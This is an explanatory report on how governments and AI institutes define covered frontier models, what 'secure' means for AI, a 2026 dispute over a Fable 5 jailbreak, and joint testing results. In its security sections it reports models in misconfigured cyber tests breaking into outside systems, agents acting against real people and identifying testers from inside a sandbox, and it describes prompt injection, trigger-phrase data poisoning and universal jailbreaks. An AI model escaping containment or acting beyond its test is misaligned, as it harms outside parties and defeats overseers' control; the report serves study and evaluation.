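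In the third step, a company can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the definition. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", meaning selected organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The company and the government choose these partners together. The public release may come later. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that nobody has said when the 30-day period starts, what would justify extending it or what happens when it runs out.

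All of this is voluntary on paper, and the order rules out reading section 3 as a licensing requirement. It looked less voluntary that summer, when officials restricted particular models weeks before the deadline for deciding which models the order covered. On 12 June the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public for nineteen days. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress calls this a de facto licensing system.

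The order contains no definition that an outsider could apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made this point to Congress in July and warned that narrow criteria, or a refusal by major developers to take part, could leave gaps in coverage. Cooley contrasts the classified test with the EU's public criteria and notes that the order directs officials to "develop and maintain" the test, presumably so that they can update it as the frontier advances. If the NSA raised the threshold whenever too many models passed it, the definition would gradually change from absolute to relative, because a model's status would depend on its rivals.

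### The August framework

The White House finished the framework for developers by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It did not publish the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models were included, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

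Outsiders know about the framework from people whom officials briefed around a White House meeting with companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) gives a matching account of the policy's scope, based on three people familiar with it. The vetting doesn't apply to open-source models or to open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run.

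If these accounts are right, the framework's definition differs from the order's. The order's test covers only cyber capabilities, with no exception for open models. The framework adds a relative condition ("state-of-the-art"), a wider and vaguer risk condition, and a condition about how the developer releases the model, which is unrelated to capability.

A practical argument for leaving open models out is that a 30-day review before release is a way of cooperating with a company that will keep control of its model. One person who spoke to Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described the review in roughly those terms, as a mechanism for cooperation before release. But safety alone would favor reviewing open models first, because nobody can recall published weights, whereas a company can withdraw or patch a closed model if something goes wrong.

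Axios also reported that various administration officials, rather than a single office, would take part in the review. This seems slightly at odds with the order, but the two are compatible if the NSA director decides a model's status and others then examine the model.

The definition was still secret in the autumn. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 25 organisations asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Most smaller and open-source developers had not seen it either. On 29 September, six large companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Two weeks later, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models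 the framework covers as an open question. An NSA official had said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). If companies agreed to that, the definition would no longer determine which models the agency sees.

### Why the verdict depends on the procedure

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the classified benchmark is a set of computer intrusion tasks and that a model becomes covered if it solves at least half of them. A certain model has a 15% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt. If the testers allow one attempt per task, they can expect a score of about 15%, and the model is not covered. If they allow ten attempts and count a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is

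1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

and the model is covered, comfortably. The verdict changes between the fourth attempt, when the expected score is 48%, and the fifth, when it is 56%. The number of attempts may take up one line in a testing protocol, and here it settles the model's legal category.

The calculation also assumes that every task is equally hard for the model, which is rarely true. A second model might solve 15% of the tasks every time and the others never, so it would score 15% with either one attempt or ten. A third might have a 30% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. It would score 15% with one attempt and about 49% with ten, just under the threshold. Testers who allowed one attempt could not tell the three models apart, but if they allowed ten, only the first would be covered.

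The right number of attempts to allow in a test depends on the attack. Someone searching a downloaded copy of a program for flaws can fail nine times with little consequence and check whether the tenth result works, while someone breaking into a bank's live network may set off an alarm on the first try. A definition that refers to "cyber capabilities" covers both, so the test's designer has to choose one or measure them separately.

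Chance also affects results near the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 48% will solve at least 25 tasks in a set of 50 about 44% of the time. Its developer could then reasonably ask for a second test, as could a regulator if the model solved fewer than 25. A rule about retests would therefore matter almost as much as the threshold.

Company thresholds have the same weakness, and they usually don't include a number. A tester can't work out what score to look for from words like "meaningful" and "significantly". Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while the science is young, which is reasonable, but it means the company's own staff have to judge whether a model meets them. OpenAI once described its deep research model, before safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A reader can't tell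 from this how much better the model would have had to be to meet the threshold.

Safeguards can also change the level a model is assigned. Microsoft's "Low" level for weapons includes a model that doesn't respond to questions about them. Read literally, this would put a very knowledgeable model at the lowest level if it refused to answer, and the same model would rise several levels if someone removed the refusals. Microsoft probably doesn't intend that reading, since it is one of the seven companies whose policies, by METR's count, commit them to drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests. But another evaluator relying only on the wording might well adopt it.

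### Three invented models under three definitions

Three invented models show how far the definitions can diverge.

Gull is a closed model with 400 billion parameters that took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It is decent at most tasks but trails the leading models on all of them, and its hacking ability is ordinary.

Wren is a small closed model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens using 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its developer distilled it from a much larger model and focused on computer security, so it hacks about as well as the best available models but is mediocre at most other things.

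Albatross is an open-weight model with 1.2 trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens using 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It is among the best models at most tasks, including hacking.

The classification needs some further assumptions:

- All three are dense general-purpose models, the compute estimates are exact, and there is no later training to add.
- Their developers offer them in both the EU and California and would cooperate with the US government if asked.
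- The Commission has not designated any of them individually, and no developer has rebutted the EU's presumption.
- The larger model that taught Wren has a trillion parameters and wrote 500 billion of Wren's training tokens. Under the EU's rules only the computation for writing that text counts towards Wren's total, and the computation for training the larger model does not.
- The federal definition is the one Axios reported, and "national security risks" means strong cyber skills, as the order suggests.

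Gull is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶. The EU therefore presumes that it carries systemic risk, although its developer could make a fair case for rebutting this, since Gull is behind the leading models in every area. It almost certainly doesn't meet the federal definition, because it is neither state-of-the-art nor dangerous in the relevant way.

Wren is well below both compute thresholds. The text that the larger model wrote adds about 10²⁴ operations under the EU's rules and brings Wren's total to 2.8 × 10²⁴. To take Wren over the EU threshold, the larger model would have had to write about 4.1 trillion tokens, or two fifths of Wren's training data, and Wren would still be far below California's threshold.

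Wren's federal status depends on whether the undefined term "state-of-the-art" refers to overall ability, which would exclude Wren, or to hacking, which would include it. Under the order alone, without the framework, Wren would be covered as long as it reached the classified score. Axios's sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to be left out, which suggests that the term refers to overall ability, but they were speaking of companies in general and not of a specialist like Wren.

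Albatross is over both compute thresholds, and publishing the weights doesn't take a model out of either category. The federal framework excludes Albatross because it is open. But a month before release, the weights are still on the developer's own servers, so Albatross is as closed as Gull. The published accounts don't settle whether the developer's plan to publish the weights is enough to make the model count as open. The table assumes that it is.

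| Model | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | US federal framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull: closed, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ordinary cyber skills | Covered, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Not covered | Almost certainly not covered |
| Wren: closed, 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, strong cyber skills | Not covered, unless the Commission designates it | Not covered | Depends on the meaning of "state-of-the-art" |
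| Albatross: open-weight, 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP, strong cyber skills | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

No model in the table is covered everywhere. One of the three falls outside both compute laws, and only the federal definition might cover it. The federal framework exempts the largest and most capable model outright.

These models are deliberately hard cases. A closed model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and was the best at hacking would probably meet all three definitions, and most institutes want to test that sort of model first. The definitions therefore disagree less about the biggest companies' flagship models than the table might suggest. They disagree about small specialist models, open models and second-tier models, which will far outnumber the flagships.

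### What the extra relevance costs

A capability definition classifies Gull and Wren better than a compute threshold does, because it excludes a large, mediocre model and can include a small, dangerous one. It also stays useful for longer, at least in its absolute form, because a line drawn at "can help an undergraduate make a nerve agent" still covers a model that reaches that capability with less compute.

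But someone has to choose a model and test it before applying such a threshold, and the federal process leaves that choice to the companies that come forward. That probably works for three or four large developers with staff in Washington. Wren's developer may not know that its model is unusual, and has little reason to volunteer if it does.

Most people settle on using compute as the filter and capability as the test. LawAI, a legal research group, took this view in its comments on a draft report to California about frontier models, calling compute thresholds an excellent initial filter and capability evaluations a promising complement. De Mooy also regards compute as a screen, not a definition of risk. This approach would exempt Gull after a test, and it would cover Albatross. It would still miss Wren, which falls below the compute threshold and so would never be tested. To catch models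 like Wren, a government needs a second way to identify them, such as the EU's power to act on a warning from its scientific panel, and the warning has to come from somebody who has tried the model.

Timing is another problem. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether a model will be covered, which is hard to reconcile with any definition based on test results. Officials reportedly encouraged companies in August to hand over models as close to release as possible. Late testing is more accurate, since an early version may be much weaker than the product, and it makes it harder for a company to get a convenient result by submitting a half-finished model. But it also leaves the company less time to change anything if the result is bad, and more money at stake in the launch.

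Even a late test can go out of date once someone fine-tunes the model or gives it better tools. De Mooy adds that some risks come from several models working together, which a test of one model doesn't measure. The order refers throughout to models, so a company that connected a covered model to new hacking tools after release might never need to ask about it again.

Outsiders can check the verdict more easily under some definitions than others. The Seoul signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but they did not say who should be able to do so. Anyone can read the threshold in a company framework, but the company usually runs the decisive tests and decides what they mean. An outside evaluator with access to the model could try to repeat those tests. The federal category relies on a classified benchmark and an unpublished framework,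 so a foreign institute could test the same model and still be unable to tell whether it is a covered frontier model.

Some of that secrecy is defensible. If the intrusion tasks were public, they would soon end up in training data, and a high score would then mean little. They might also show attackers what to try. De Mooy accepts that some details should stay classified, and notes that export-control rules have long published thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. The comparison is limited because anyone who has an encryption program can count the bits in its key. If the NSA announced a threshold of 50%, a developer could not tell whether a model met it without knowing the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring rules.

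## What does it mean to call an AI system secure?

People who call an AI system secure can mean any of five things: that nobody can steal the model, that outsiders cannot corrupt or hijack it, that its users cannot get harmful help from it, that its capabilities do not threaten a country, or that it cannot escape its test environment. A system can be secure in one sense but not another. For example, a company could guard a model's files extremely well and still let any paying customer talk it into writing ransomware.

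| Sense of "secure" | What needs protecting | From whom or what |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | The model's trained parameters | Thieves, including foreign spies and the developer's own staff |
| Resistance to attack | The system and the people who rely on it | Outsiders who manipulate its inputs or its training data |
| Resistance to misuse | The user's potential victims | The user |
| National security | A country's infrastructure and its lead over rivals | Hostile states and criminals who get hold of the model's capabilities |
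| Containment | Computers and people outside the test | The model under test |

### Protecting the weights

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run the model without the developer's filters, so stealing the weights bypasses most of the other protections.

The usual reference is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the think tank RAND. It lists 38 ways to get at the weights and proposes five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop. At level 1, the attacker is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. At level 3, it is about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. At level 5, it is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

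Assessors inspect the developer's defences, attack some of them, and judge who could get through the rest. Testing a model on a set of tasks cannot measure these security levels. At the higher levels, the assessors' judgement is largely informed opinion, because they cannot rehearse a billion-dollar attack.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice mostly uses "security" in this sense. Developers who sign it must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. They set this goal themselves, so two developers can comply while preparing for theft by very different attackers. The chapter puts resistance to jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, under "safety". The British institute, which has "Security" in its name, tests jailbreaks as a central part of its work, so a British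 security finding could be evidence about safety as the EU chapter uses the word.

Developers tend to protect weights more heavily as models become more dangerous. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model and tightened access to them after deciding that the model might reach the company's highest level of cyber capability. Weight security no longer matters for an open-weight model like Albatross once it is released.

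### Withstanding attack

Cybersecurity specialists usually mean something broader by "secure". NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework lists "secure and resilient" among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. A system is secure in this sense if it maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. It is resilient if it can withstand unexpected events or recover from them. NIST's examples of security problems include manipulated inputs, poisoned training data and the theft of models, so its definition also covers weight security. "Safe" is a separate characteristic concerning danger to life, health, property and the environment.

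The British government's voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security, published in January 2025, sets out 13 principles for AI systems, from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on it that April and later a European standard, EN 304 223. These documents apply to ordinary AI products as well as frontier models. They mostly describe things an organisation should do, such as keeping track of its data and models, assessing threats and testing before release. An auditor can check whether a company has done these things, but that doesn't measure how often an attack on its product would work.

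Developers measure how well a model resists attacks by simulating them. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read while working for somebody else. OpenAI reports that the share of such attacks its models withstood in an automated test rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra.

Both numbers look high, but attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, as in the examples with Heron, the chances of withstanding a hundred of them before and after the improvement would be

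0.9623¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02 and 0.9979¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.81

The improvement is therefore much larger than it looks. But even the better model would have only about a 12% chance of withstanding a thousand attempts. This figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which real ones are not. An attacker who learns from failures will succeed more often than this, and one who keeps repeating a failed trick will succeed less often.

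Security scores also depend on the choice of test. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol withstood nearly all prompt injections that came through connected services but only 91% of those from search results and other tools. By September OpenAI had retired both tests because recent models scored too close to the top for the tests to be informative. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores on its harmful-response benchmarks across system cards, because its policies, graders and data keep changing. Two governments using separate tests have even less reason to expect their scores to match.

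Data poisoning is harder to test for. The attacker plants material in the training data so that the model misbehaves later, perhaps only when it encounters a particular phrase. A tester who doesn't know the phrase could run thousands of ordinary prompts and see nothing wrong. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't been poisoned, which is a problem for CAISI, whose instructions include looking for backdoors in foreign systems. Research by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in October 2025 suggested that poisoning attacks may be easier than researchers had believed.

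### Resisting misuse

When the institutes test the security of other people's products, they mostly test for misuse, where the attacker is the user. Experts pose as malicious users and try to get answers that the developer's policies forbid. They look especially for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of malicious requests.

The most detailed official figures are in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also compared two leading systems released six months apart by attacking their safeguards against biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system's safeguards and more than 7 hours to defeat the later system's, about 40 times as long. A pass-or-fail report would have recorded both systems as failures and would not have shown the improvement.

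The same system can also be well protected against one kind of misuse and badly protected against another. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher from the institute, describes a single model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems. Open-weight models are especially hard to protect because users can switch off any extra filters and train away the refusals.

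More capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards. UK AISI found that general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097) across the systems in a public attack competition. It attributes the differences in robustness mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

The institute's more recent findings on cyber misuse give less precise times. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 states that the British testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's launch in July 2026, some within hours. OpenAI had spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, so the defender's effort is a poor guide to how much effort an attacker will need.

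Later that month, the research group FAR.AI reported a result that seems to contradict the British one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by more than a hundredfold. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two best models, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it below an estimated $14,000.

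Both results can be right. OpenAI says it fixed the specific attacks reported before launch, so the version FAR.AI tested was probably harder to break. The attackers were also different. At an invented rate of $500 an hour, an expert who succeeds in five hours would cost $2,500, well under $14,000. But someone with $2,500 and no contacts might not be able to hire one of the few people who can do it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also mentions a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

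Some tests cover only the model, while others cover the whole system. OpenAI's own jailbreak scores come from testing the main model without the classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers) that protect the public product. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes attacks by the American and British institutes on Anthropic's classifiers.

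Any figure for misuse resistance should come with the rate at which the system refuses legitimate requests, because a system that refused everything would be impossible to misuse but also useless.

### National security and containment

When officials call a model a national security risk, they usually mean what it can do for whoever controls it. The test is then a capability evaluation, such as the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409. A model with excellent safeguards can still fail such an evaluation. In June 2026 an administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Anthropic's Mythos (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

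This sense of the word depends heavily on who has the model. The ability to find flaws in software can help a hospital repair its network, but it can also help a criminal break into it. The government wanted its own staff to have capabilities that it worried about others having. Three days after signing the order, President Trump signed a memorandum directing agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

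Containment concerns the model's own actions during a test. In 2026, several cyber tests failed to keep models away from real targets. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which misconfigured tests gave Claude models internet access and the models broke into outside systems. In a separate incident during UK AISI's own testing, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations.

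The British institute then published an account of its work on "a more secure environment" for evaluating dangerous capabilities, where "secure" means that the model can't get out. In March it had released a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes, the closed-off computing environments in which testers run them. In another experiment, an agent inside a sandbox worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, despite some initial countermeasures. After its own incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and added monitoring that can alert staff to stop a run.

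A sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain a newer one, so it needs retesting whenever the models improve. The precautions can also change the scores. If Northern cuts off all internet access and Southern lets the model download tools, Southern may well measure stronger hacking ability in the same model.

### Against whom, with what budget and for how long?

In all five senses, a claim that something is secure is incomplete until somebody says what it is secure against. A complete claim about a system's safeguards would be that an attacker with a certain level of skill and access, spending no more than a certain amount over a certain period, has at most a certain chance of reaching a particular goal. In symbols, it has the form

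P(goal reached | attacker, access, budget, time) ≤ *p*

Suppose Northern calls Heron secure because ten novices with $1,000 each failed to jailbreak it in two weeks, and Southern calls Heron's rival secure because one expert with $1,000 failed in a day. These results don't show which model has the better safeguards, because the novices had more time and more people, while the expert had more skill.

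Northern's pass would show that Heron met Southern's standard only if Northern's test had been at least as hard in every respect. If the same expert had also spent two weeks on Heron, with the same goal and at least the same access and budget, Heron's pass would have met Southern's standard too. RAND avoids much of this difficulty by raising the attacker's skill, money and time together from one level to the next. Certificates under Common Criteria, an older scheme for IT products, also come with a statement of the threats considered.

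Reporting the time to a successful attack is better than reporting a pass, but that time depends partly on luck. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of work, and each British figure comes from a single attempt. Two equally robust systems would then produce a gap as large as the one between 10 minutes and 7 hours, in that order, in only about one in 43 comparisons, so the 40-fold improvement is probably real. A threefold gap would appear by chance in one in four comparisons, and two institutes could easily mistake it for a real difference.

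Security claims also go out of date. Somebody may publish a new jailbreak the day after a test, or the developer may fix the one that the testers found. A passing result without a date is therefore nearly useless for comparison, even if the report specifies the attacker and the budget.

### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was serious enough to justify withdrawing it. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards. Mythos went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, while Fable went to the public with strong safeguards against cyber misuse. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British institute, private organisations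 and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable's guardrails. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive also told the Treasury secretary on 11 June. The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem. The NSA replied that the guardrails could indeed be stripped away, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

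On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce Department's letter followed that afternoon. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a specific company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The licence requirement covered access by any foreign national, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

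The public evidence about the flaw comes mostly from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried other models on the same problems, weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

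Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. A group of security specialists similarly said in an open letter that the directive had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it" (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)).

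Officials saw the same event very differently. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, argued that a bypass allowing somebody to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be anything but serious (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). He also accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*).

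Anthropic judged the flaw by what the researchers had obtained from the model, while officials judged it by what the safeguards were holding back. Similarly, if a burglar picks a pharmacy's lock and takes only aspirin, the owner can fairly point out that aspirin is sold everywhere, while the police may worry more about the lock. The seriousness of the break-in depends on whether the same trick would also open the cabinet with the dangerous drugs.

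The published evidence favors Anthropic's side of that argument. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, and the government has published nothing to show otherwise. The government hadn't even published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and it gave Moussouris the report. Its later list of what Fable should block also includes exploit development, and code that demonstrates an exploit is at least close to that, even if the exploit is simple.

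Two parts of the US government seem to have assessed the same safeguards differently. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The NSA had said that it was possible to remove them. Both statements can be true, because safeguards can be much stronger than any earlier ones and someone may still be able to remove them. But the statements support opposite decisions if an official only wants to know whether Fable is secure.

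The quality of the safeguards may not have been the only reason for the directive. Tom's Hardware relays a report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak. According to Herrera and Nolan, the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable launched.

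The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during routine coding. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referring to an evaluation of "diversion risks" when he withdrew the controls. Diversion is an export-control term for goods reaching people who shouldn't have them, so the official reason concerned who might get the models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. The department did not specify how serious a future jailbreak would have to be for it to do so.

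Anthropic has drafted such a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft, published in July, scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops at level 0. Assessors can raise a level if they think the formula understates the danger.

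Under this draft, Amazon's finding would probably start at 0, because other public models could do the same things. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have scored much higher than one that did so today, when every scanner detects it.

That is a sensible way to decide whether withdrawing one product would hinder attackers, but it is less useful for tracking the danger from AI as a whole. As public models improve, the same jailbreak scores lower, even if it would let a criminal do just as much damage. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biology avoids this drift but is less useful for measuring what an attacker would gain from one more model.

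### From "safety" to "security"

The British and American institutes both dropped "Safety" from their names in 2025. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar shift in federal policy, away from concerns such as aligning AI with human values and towards protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks.

In Britain, testing has changed less than the institute's new name suggests. When the government renamed the institute, it said the new body would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it announced a team to work on criminal misuse. But the institute still studies problems that are not security problems in the ordinary sense. The Trends Report, published ten months after the renaming, covered political persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots, and in April 2026 the institute published a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want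 to hear.

The American centre's instructions are narrower. An institute following them closely would have little reason to test whether a chatbot misleads voters or gives bad medical advice, unless somebody had tampered with it.

There is a reasonable case for narrowing the work. Evaluators can design a definite test when they know the attacker and the attacker's goal. Governments disagree about what counts as a biased or otherwise harmful answer, but few want criminals to have better hacking tools. Security agencies also know things about real attackers that academic laboratories don't, and a small institute can't test for everything.

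Critics mostly object to how decisions are made once they become a matter of security. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that governments are moving decisions about who may use frontier models out of open politics and into a small group that applies undisclosed criteria. It accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention, but raises the concern that the focus on a few closed models draws attention away from open ones and from basic defences such as proper authentication and protection against phishing.

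Secret criteria also make evaluations harder to compare, as with the federal cyber benchmark. Two institutes may test for the same threat but be unable to tell each other which attackers they considered.

The containment failures raise a different problem, because no malicious user told the models in those tests to attack real organisations. Evaluators who tested only for what hostile people could do with a model, or to it, would have had no reason to look for this behaviour. UK AISI published an investigation of its own incident in October 2026 and called the model's behaviour an alignment failure, a term from the older vocabulary of safety.

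## What have the institutes learned from testing the same models together?

The Network has published three joint testing exercises, one from 2024 and two from 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise up to October 2026. The members were more interested in comparing testing methods than in rating the models, so they mostly used public benchmarks and models that anyone could download.

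| Exercise | Models tested | Tasks | Who ran the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, a benchmark in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| Languages and hacking, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B; only Mistral Large for hacking | Harmful requests in ten languages; two hacking benchmarks | Singapore; United Kingdom for hacking |
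| Agents, July 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and leaks, two more for hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; two hacking benchmarks | Singapore; United Kingdom, EU AI Office and Australia for hacking |

The pilot was the only straightforward comparison between institutes. Three of them tested the same model separately and then compared their scores. In the later exercises, one or a few institutes usually ran the tests, and the interesting differences were between languages, settings and graders.

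### The pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They knew that strong models already scored near the top, but this hardly mattered because they were studying their own testing methods. All three teams showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports a first score of 89.9% for Singapore, and scores of 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States.

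The teams then exchanged code and transcripts and traced the differences to output parsing and length limits. A model that writes out its reasoning gives a long answer, and the testing software has to find the final number in it. If the software cuts the answer short, or picks up a number from an intermediate step, it marks a correct solution wrong. After the teams debugged the code together, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so the first setup had missed about 83 correct answers.

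The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, a difference of about 21 problems. The British team seems to have used different solved examples, which may account for some of the difference.

On the second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The model reads a passage and answers questions about it, some of which can't be answered from the passage. The British team gave basic instructions with no examples and got a score of 73.3. Singapore gave basic instructions with four examples and got 77.5. The American team spent longer on its prompt, asked the model to reason first, and got 82.7.

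These are F1 scores, which give partial credit. If *P* is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer and *R* is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the correct answer is "12 October 1492" and the model writes "Columbus landed on 12 October 1492". Half of the model's words belong to the answer and the whole answer is there, so *P* is 0.5, *R* is 1 and F1 is 0.67. An instruction to give only the date would raise the score to 1 without improving the model's understanding of the passage. Part of the American lead could come from answers with fewer extra words, but how much is hard to tell because the American team changed both the instructions and the reasoning.

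Only the American institute ran the third benchmark. Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the worked examples were in English even when the questions were not, so some of the gap may have come from the test.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's compute threshold but below California's. The model's legal category did not affect any of these comparisons.

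### Harmful requests in ten languages

The second exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. The members took 699 English prompts about violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and translated all or some of them into nine languages. Singapore's institute put the prompts to the two models and had a third model judge the responses. People from the participating institutes then graded the responses in languages they knew.

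On average, the human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Protection was usually slightly weaker outside English, and it was weakest against jailbreaking. In Japan's tests, attacks that tried to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

How good a model looked also depended on who graded it. People and the judge model disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Japan published the full counts for 400 responses from each model to one set of prompts:

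| Model | Unacceptable according to people | Unacceptable according to the judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 (20.3%) | 41 (10.3%) |
| Model 2 | 30 (7.5%) | 11 (2.8%) |

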